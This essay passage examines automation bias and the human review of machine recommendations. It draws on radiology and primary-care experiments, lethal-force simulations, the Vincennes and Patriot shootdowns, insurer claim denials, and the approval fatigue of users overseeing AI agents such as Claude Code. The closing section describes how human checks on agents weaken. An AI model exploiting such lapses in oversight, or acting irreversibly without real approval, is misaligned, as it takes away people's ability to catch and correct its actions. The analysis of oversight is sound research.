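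It is less clear whether the crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias. They had a minute to decide, believed they were about to die and had almost no other evidence. Many careful people would have fired. The stronger criticism applies to the army, which had taught them to trust the classification and sent them to a war where it was less reliable. Retraining the operator would therefore address only part of the cause. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that automation bias has already harmed users and bystanders, in ways ranging from false legal accusations to death.

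### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

A radiologist usually has more time than a missile crew and can examine the same image as the software. The best-known test of whether these advantages protect radiologists from accepting wrong recommendations is a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

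The radiologists usually chose the correct category when the AI suggested it, but usually chose a wrong one when the AI's suggestion was wrong. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones chose the correct category for fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

Experience made a larger difference in a newer experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every resident saw right estimates for some cases and wrong ones for others. The table shows how often each group of doctors chose the correct BI-RADS category in the first experiment and the correct next step in the patient's care in the second.

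| Experiment | Doctors | Correct with right AI advice | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

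For cases of cancer, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent when the AI's estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 for the right ones, but they often still did not overrule the AI. The senior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1, and they overruled most of them. They had all completed a rotation in breast imaging and may simply have known the correct answer. The cases were written reports, so the experiment also left out the hardest part of the job, which is finding the abnormality in an image.

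*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in the arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had so few readers that one cautious or confident person could account for much of the difference.

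Experience may protect a reviewer less when the software fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. The readers found a median of 71 per cent of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it, but 39 per cent when they worked with it. The researchers deliberately filled the test with errors, and ten readers are too few to give a reliable figure for ordinary screening. The drop is consistent with Skitka's experiment, in which students missed gauges they could easily have seen.

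Dratsch's experiment has further limits. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and presented them as an AI's. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not measure how often they follow it in practice. The true rate could be lower, because real mistakes may be less obviously planted and real patients give doctors a reason to be careful. It could also be higher, since Wolfe's volunteers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer.

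Comparing right advice with wrong advice also exaggerates the harm, because part of the fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. To isolate the harm, researchers need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake by themselves. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this by running their AI in the background even when doctors could not see it. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not.

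The doctors would have made many of the "accepted" errors without the AI, because the same misleading symptoms led both them and the AI to the wrong answer. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, because there were few cases.

Reviewers may accept wrong recommendations for reasons that aren't specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. If this holds elsewhere, a surgeon who follows an AI system's wrong recommendation to amputate might have followed the same recommendation from a senior colleague. Replacing the software with a committee would then not remove the error, though software can repeat it across many hospitals in a day.

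### When advice helps and when people catch its errors

The habits that lead reviewers to accept wrong recommendations also lead them to accept right ones, and most recommendations from good software are right. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would change their minds after committing to an answer, in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Fifty American physicians watched an actor playing a patient describe tiredness and breathlessness after a walk, looked at a heart trace and answered four questions about the patient's care. They then received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and could revise each answer.

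The actor playing the patient was a white man for 25 of the physicians and a Black woman for the other 25. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent in the first group and from 63 to 80 per cent in the second. Much of the gain came from the first question, which only 12 per cent had initially answered correctly. The guidelines called for a full dose of aspirin and a referral to the emergency department. Most of the physicians had instead ordered a stress test within two or three days, and a quarter had asked the patient to come back in a week. A physician who gave either of those answers and then ignored the AI would have left the patient in danger.

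Goh and colleagues used a single case and had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The AI also received a written description of the heart trace, which included a subtle change that the physicians had to find for themselves. The trial measured willingness to accept good advice and could not show whether the physicians would have refused bad advice. When the researchers gave the same case to a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the same mistake most of the physicians had made. If those physicians had received that answer, they would have had no disagreement to make them reconsider.

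Doctors with access to good advice may not use it. In an earlier trial described by Sánchez, 50 physicians assessed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with GPT-4 may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial tested neither explanation. In the simulated consultations of Cusacovich and colleagues, by contrast, AI raised the share of cases in which doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. That comparison favoured the AI because the doctors without it could not use any reference material, and one of the researchers works for the AI's maker.

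The strongest evidence that AI advice helps comes from trials with real patients. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, reviewed by Sánchez, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. The rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds was no worse. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software that marks possible polyps raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Sánchez suggests that such systems help because they point to a particular spot that the doctor can inspect at once, whereas checking a complete diagnosis means repeating most of the reasoning. A targeting officer who wants to know who is inside a building marked on a map faces the same problem as a doctor checking a complete diagnosis, even though the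 mark points to a particular spot.

People can also catch errors in daily work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, studies screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has given the screeners a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some scores, which the researchers later corrected.

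The screeners had changed their decisions when the county introduced the software, so they were taking it into account. But although nobody had told them about the fault, they followed the software's scores less often when those scores were wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

The screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they had other information that could make a score look strange. They were also experienced at making these decisions without a score. The researchers judged the errors by comparing the displayed scores with the corrected ones, not with what later happened to the children. Their result therefore shows that screeners could detect a faulty calculation, but not that they could tell when a correctly calculated score was a poor guide to a particular child. In those cases, the call and the records might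 have misled them too.

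## Experiments on decisions to use lethal force

Earlier experiments studied pilots, radiologists and child-protection screeners, none of whom were deciding whether to kill someone. The prospect of killing the wrong person might make a reviewer check more carefully, or make her so unsure of herself that she accepts someone else's answer. Five studies since 2024 have simulated decisions to use lethal force, with conflicting results. In one, a robot's random opinions changed most participants' minds about whether to fire. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the target came from software than when it came from a human analyst.

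### When an adviser contradicts a first answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. On each of 12 flights, a participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies were there, and a tilde (~) meant civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its mark. The participant had to remember which mark it had carried, say how confident she was and listen to a robot's opinion. She could then change her answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

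The robot agreed with half of the participants' first answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of whether they were correct. The participants did not know this, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike. The researchers also told them in the instructions that enemies left alive would harm civilians, so refusing every strike carried a risk too.

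Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with students in a laboratory and again with American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

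After a disagreement, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than coin tosses. There were only two possible answers, and people's first answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them at random mostly contradicted right answers. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer, so accuracy over the whole task fell by only about half as much as the table suggests. Agreement also raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although it was random and gave them no information.

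The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students who sat in front of a life-sized humanoid changed their decisions about as often as those who saw it projected on a screen. Online participants changed 68 or 69 per cent of the answers the robot contradicted when it talked to them throughout the task, and 65 per cent when it only displayed its answers in a text box.

Whether the participants were foolish to change their answers depends on what they believed about the robot. Let *c* be the chance that a participant's first answer is right and *r* the chance that the robot's is, and suppose that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the robot's answer are

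*r* × (1 − *c*) / (*c* × (1 − *r*)),

which is greater than 1 whenever *r* is greater than *c*. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should go with whichever of the two is more reliable. The online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. If they were right about that, it made sense to switch.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but that would have been hard in 12 trials. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have agreed with a typical student on about eight photographs, while the robot in the experiment, which answered at random, agreed on six. The accurate robot would also have agreed on six or fewer about one time in six by chance. The participants' mistake was to believe that the robot could do the task when their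 only evidence was its own claims. A targeting officer who never learns which strikes hit the wrong building has little more evidence about whether his software works.

Participants were less likely to abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one, and those who kept their answers had been more confident from the start. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which makes sense if a wrong strike is worse than a missed one. Suppose an operator is 60 per cent sure that a building holds civilians, and software that is right 80 per cent of the time says it holds enemies. Bayes' rule gives a 73 per cent chance of enemies. That would be enough to justify a strike if the two mistakes were equally bad, but not if a wrong strike did twenty times as much harm.

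Holbrook's experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have given in as readily to a person. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made that comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft and then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. On the harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden.

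In most trials, participants gave a first answer, then received an identification from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the remaining trials they received no advice. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the adviser's identification was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Kahn and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The study provides little evidence about real experts, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered its questions about AI correctly, and the researchers'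 index of AI background depended mostly on familiarity and everyday use.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only on the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

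| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of the trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The second and fourth rows measure the same behaviour against different totals. The fourth is more useful because it excludes trials in which the advice was right and adjusts for factors such as age, sex and practice scores. On that measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

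The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably misleading, because they seem to include trials in which the AI confirmed the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues say they looked for trials in which the AI contradicted that answer, but their totals are close to the expected number of all easy trials with AI advice. Each of the 702 civilians had five easy trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 1,560 trials. The reported total is 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the reported total is 516.

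That matters because the paper counts advice as followed only if a participant switched to it. A cadet who answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept hers would then count as having rejected correct advice. If about half the advice was correct, as the random design implies, the published figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. Most of these people probably already agreed with the AI. The paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias therefore rests on a doubtful count. The figures for wrong advice are more reliable, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer made an error.

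Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the difference between the two groups. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians were right only 52 per cent of the time in practice trials, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. A clear gap between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, though five trials are a rough measure of skill.

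The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The cadets answered three years later, after the director of a course they were taking invited them, and received a tiny amount of course credit. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

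Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still being tested. This made almost no difference to the civilians' answers. Neither group responded very differently to an AI than to a human analyst. This fits the medical experiment, in which the same wrong advice misled physicians by a similar amount whether it came from a machine or an expert. Some apparent deference to AI may therefore be deference to any adviser who seems competent.

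### Approving a strike and deciding to shoot

Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments committed to an answer before hearing the advice, but a targeting officer often sees the target the software nominates first. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) comes closer to the officer's situation. The researchers built a replica of an AI targeting system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

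The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike was expected to cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, by Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

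The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains why either result seemed possible before the experiment. Soldiers might defer to software because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worry about the software's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume deference without testing it, and that they ignore research showing that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He also calls his own work a single study with clear limitations.

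The result challenges the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends, but it could arise without any special dislike of machines. Suppose an officer believes that an analyst's nominations are right 93 per cent of the time and the software's 88 per cent. For an isolated weapons store, where a mistake would do little harm, he might need to be 70 per cent sure, so he approves nominations from both. For a flat in a crowded building, he might need to be 90 per cent sure, so he approves only the analyst's. The gap in approvals appears when many civilians are at risk, even though his opinion of the software has not changed.

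Whether this is algorithm aversion depends on how accurate the software is. An experiment that changes only the named source can show that the source affects approval, but not which source deserves more trust in a real war.

As in the hypothetical headquarters, approval rates do not show whether soldiers would catch wrong recommendations. The extra software nominations they refused might have been all wrong or all right.

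An officer can prefer analysts to software and still rely on the software too much. If the software is right only half the time, and officers approve 80 per cent of its nominations and 90 per cent of the analysts', they show some aversion to the software but still approve far more of its nominations than its accuracy warrants. So when Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, he means that participants did not favour AI over human intelligence. He did not measure how many wrong targets they would approve.

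The finding about detail is similarly ambiguous. The gap could close because participants became more willing to approve the AI's strikes or less willing to approve the analysts'. More approvals would be an improvement only if the extra strikes were justified.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a 2026 Australian Army occasional paper, covers a faster decision, whether to shoot. It concerns AI software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen. In simulations at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 81 cadets had to shoot or hold fire when the AI's labels were right, wrong or absent. The researchers detected no effect on the cadets' decisions.

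The study supports neither of the expectations about such software that the Australian Army Research Centre describes. Some people hoped it would prevent mistakes that soldiers make when they are short of information and time, and others feared that soldiers would take less care if they could blame a machine. The researchers suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw themselves, and they warn against hasty conclusions.

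The Australian study had only 81 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The adjusted difference between the American cadets and civilians in following wrong advice was ten percentage points, and measuring it took hundreds of people. The Australian result is therefore weak evidence that the labels made no difference, but somewhat better evidence that they did not dominate the cadets' decisions. If the cadets had followed wrong labels as often as Holbrook's participants followed the robot, even a small study would probably have detected the effect.

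### Why the results differ

The five studies asked different questions of different people, so their results are less contradictory than they seem.

| Study | Participants | Evidence of their own | What the adviser did | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online adults | Memory of a photograph seen for 0.65 seconds | Agreed or disagreed with a first answer at random | Changed answers and accuracy |
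| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | An aircraft to identify in 7 or 10 seconds | Identified it after a first answer | Changed answers |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | As above | As above | Changed answers and errors |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Information supplied with the proposed strike | Supplied the case for a strike | Willingness to approve |
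| *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* | 81 Australian cadets | The scene on the screen | Labelled people and objects | Decision to shoot |

How well participants could judge for themselves can partly explain the first three. Holbrook's participants could not look at a photograph's mark again and had to rely on a fading memory. Many had little confidence in their first answer, so even modest trust in the robot was enough to change it. The American cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide and had done well in practice. The Australian cadets could see the scene, and the software seems to have influenced them least.

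This explanation also fits Holbrook's experiment, where the participants who stood by their answers had been more confident in them. It is only a partial explanation, because no study varied only the quality of people's own evidence. The Australian simulation and the drone game also differed in what the AI did, how much time people had and who took part.

If the explanation is right, the same officer might respond differently to different nominations, depending on the evidence he has. When he has live video of armed men loading a rocket launcher, a wrong label will probably not persuade him that they are farmers. When he has only a map reference and a confidence level, he is less able to check the label than Holbrook's participants, who could at least consult a memory. He might still reject the nomination, but only because of his general opinion of the software or the number of civilians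 at risk. The Israeli experiments may have measured mainly those two things.

It also matters whether people make their own judgment before they see the software's. Those who have already answered "civilian" notice when the software's label is "enemy", and some will stick to their answer. If they see the label first, they may never form a separate opinion, as happened to many radiologists who saw a suggested rating with each mammogram. The aircraft studies may therefore underestimate how often a reviewer would accept a wrong nomination seen first. But answering first gives only limited protection, since Holbrook's participants did so and still abandoned their answers most of the time.

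Most of this evidence does not cover omission errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not show what people overlook when a system gives none. No participant in these experiments had to search for a danger the adviser had not mentioned while also dealing with the targets it had mentioned.

The studies of soldiers suggest that military participants are less deferential to AI than civilians, but the evidence is thin. Only Kahn and colleagues tested both groups on the same task. Their cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the civilians. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. Most of the cadets were in their early twenties, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and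 mid- and late-career officers, who may behave differently.

The Israeli personnel may have had their own reasons for caution. Journalists had reported widely on Lavender and The Gospel, and on the accusation that soldiers too readily approved the targets these systems recommended. A participant who knew this might distrust the software, or might want to show researchers that he didn't approve strikes without thinking. He could be sincere and still behave differently in a headquarters at night, with a long list of targets and a commander waiting. This is one reason the experimental result is compatible with reports of very short reviews in Gaza.

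None of the decisions in these studies could kill anyone or let an enemy escape to attack the participant's own unit. It is hard to predict how real danger would change the results, because people might refuse more nominations for fear of killing a family or approve more for fear of losing comrades. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not especially stressful and did not resemble real military procedures.

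The experiments were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, including the questions about AI. Holbrook's participants decided 12 times whether to fire and never learned whether they had been right. A reviewer who works with the same software for months has time to get used to it, hear about its failures and find out which colleagues get into trouble for refusing targets.

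In the drone and aircraft experiments, about half of the opinions were wrong or random. No army would knowingly keep using a targeting system that unreliable, and people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. The cadets' figure of 8.3 per cent therefore cannot be used to estimate how often trained officers would accept a wrong target.

### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

A real shootdown shows that reviewers under extreme pressure can disregard correct information. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

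The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' account that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly identified the aircraft. Aegis recorded correct data showing the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But the crew had to decide what the aircraft was, and they mistook it for an F-14 fighter.

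One operator reported a military transponder code, which he may have picked up from a different aircraft still at Bandar Abbas. Others announced that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so he relied on his crew or a smaller display for it. The aircraft had not answered radio warnings.

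The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part in the shootdown. The crew had been expecting an attack, and once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, they interpreted new information to fit that identification.

The crew failed to use the information they had, but it is doubtful that algorithm aversion was the reason. There is no sign that they ignored the altitude because it came from a computer, and they readily believed the military transponder code, which also came through the ship's own equipment. The captain may never have compared the altitude on the system with the reports he was hearing, in which case he did not knowingly overrule it.

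The software used by the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 classified the friendly aircraft as a missile, whereas the computer on the Vincennes had correct data. Both crews believed they were under attack and had little time to look for evidence that they were not. Telling operators to trust the computer more might have helped on the Vincennes, but it was part of what went wrong in the Patriot units. When Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the Vincennes findings, he recommended improving how Aegis displayed information such as altitude.

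## How volume and time pressure change the review

The crew of the USS Vincennes had only minutes to decide because they believed an aircraft was about to attack them. Reviewers can be just as short of time without an attack if software makes recommendations faster than they can check them.

### The time available for each decision

If *R* reviewers each have *M* minutes a day for reviewing, and the software makes *N* recommendations a day, the average time for each recommendation is

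*t* = *R* × *M* / *N*.

Suppose a headquarters has ten targeting officers who each spend 500 minutes a day checking target nominations. With 1,000 nominations a day, they have five minutes for each. The army then installs software that makes 5,000 nominations a day. If the number of officers stays the same, they have one minute for each.

As before, 10 per cent of the nominations are wrong, and a five-minute check catches 60 per cent of the errors. The table compares a day with the old software to a day with the new, both if the detection rate stays the same and if it falls.

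| | Nominations | Minutes for each | Wrong nominations | Detection rate | Wrong strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| New software, detection rate holds | 5,000 | 1 | 500 | 60% | 200 |
| New software, detection rate falls | 5,000 | 1 | 500 | 12% | 440 |

The detection rate might hold if the officers used to spend four of the five minutes waiting for files to load. Even then, wrong strikes rise fivefold because nominations do. In the last row, a proper check still takes five minutes, so the officers can check only 1,000 nominations and they approve the other 4,000 unread. They catch 60 errors a day, as many as before.

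More generally, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let a proper check take *c* minutes and expose a share *s* of the errors. If the reviewers check as many recommendations as they have time for and approve the rest, the number of wrong ones they approve is

*w* × (*N* − *s* × *R* × *M* / *c*).

Faster software produces more recommendations but doesn't give reviewers more time. Once reviewers run out of time, each additional recommendation is as likely to lead to a wrong action as it would be without any human review.

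The officers can improve on this by checking the doubtful nominations first, if they can tell which ones are doubtful. But a longer list may also be worse, because an army can get more nominations by letting the software accept weaker evidence. In that case, *w* rises along with *N*.

An army can avoid the extra wrong strikes by treating every unchecked nomination as refused. The ten officers would again approve 40 wrong strikes a day. The army would also miss about 3,600 real targets among the 4,000 nominations the officers never reached, although an army with aircraft for only 1,000 strikes a day could not have attacked most of those anyway. A longer list is dangerous mainly when commanders expect approvals to increase with it.

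### Long watches, rare errors and frequent alerts

Even a reviewer who has enough time may not stay attentive throughout. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed signs of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock with a pointer that moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Volunteers who alternated half-hours of watching and rest did not get worse.

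A targeting officer has a new nomination to read every minute, while Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do between jumps, but being busy does not necessarily protect him from a decline in performance. Raja Parasuraman found in 1979 that people became less able to tell signals from other events when the events came quickly and they had to compare each one with something in memory. Both conditions apply to an officer who works through a queue of 5,000 nominations and has to remember what real command posts look like.

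Professionals can review many cases without detecting fewer problems as they go, at least over short periods. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in English breast screening, where two people examine each woman's mammograms. For half of the batches, the second reader read the mammograms in the opposite order, so that the two readers would not both be tired when they reached the same woman's images. Among nearly 1.2 million women, reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found, and readers did not find fewer cancers towards the end of a batch. But a batch contained only about 30 women on average, so the trial does not show what happens at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

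Reviewers can miss errors because errors are rare, not only because they are tired. In Wolfe's study, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed a far larger share of them when tools were rare. People who almost never find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. Both habits save time and nearly always lead to the right answer, because there is usually nothing to find.

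Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the images they read. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an American hospital's screening service. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers, but only 12 per cent when the same images were read in a test where half showed cancer.

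Software can help by warning the reviewer about possible errors, but people learn to dismiss warnings that are usually irrelevant. Hospital prescribing software alerts doctors to allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2018) found that staff in an American hospital overrode 73 per cent of the common types of alert for inpatients. The researchers judged about 60 per cent of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

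The number of alerts seems to matter as well as their quality. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Patients who trigger many reminders are often sicker and need more of the visit for their care, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole drop.

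Heavy workloads can make the same people ignore warnings from software and approve its recommendations. A doctor who overrides an alert and an officer who clicks through a list of targets may both be choosing the button that lets the work continue, even though the doctor is rejecting the software's advice and the officer is accepting it.

### Insurance claims

In March 2023, ProPublica described an extreme case at Cigna, an American health insurer. Software called PxDx flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor could then sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time.

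Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching billing codes, not AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim comes to about 100 hours of work for all 300,000 claims. The doctors could have divided that time unevenly, for example by studying 400 difficult claims for 15 minutes each and signing the rest unread. However they divided it, hardly any of the claims could have had a proper medical review.

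A doctor's signature added little if the codes settled whether Cigna should pay, and the company could have let the software decide openly. But if the decision needed medical judgment, 1.2 seconds was too short to exercise it. Either way, the patient received a denial with a doctor's name on it. The denials were reversible in principle because patients could appeal, but ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent to do so, which would leave most denials in place.

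### Approval prompts from AI agents

Users of AI agents now do a similar job. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents ask the user's permission before a risky step. Some of these steps are hard to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential document to a customer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper points out that users want the agent to finish their work but are also supposed to interrupt it to look for mistakes. To judge a single step properly, a user may need to remember the agent's plan and previous actions, and anticipate the step's consequences. Experienced programmers take shortcuts instead,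 such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

The AI company Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

Another Anthropic study, published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. That may be a better use of their attention when they can repair a mistake, but interrupting the agent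 can't undo an action such as sending a document.

The same study estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models were irreversible. If that is right, an agent that asked permission only for irreversible actions would interrupt its user about once in 125 actions, which might be rare enough that she would still read the prompts. But the agent or its developer has to recognise irreversible actions in advance, which is difficult because deleting a file, for example, may be harmless or disastrous depending on whether a backup exists. Anthropic's own estimate relied on Claude to classify the actions.

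### Lavender in Gaza

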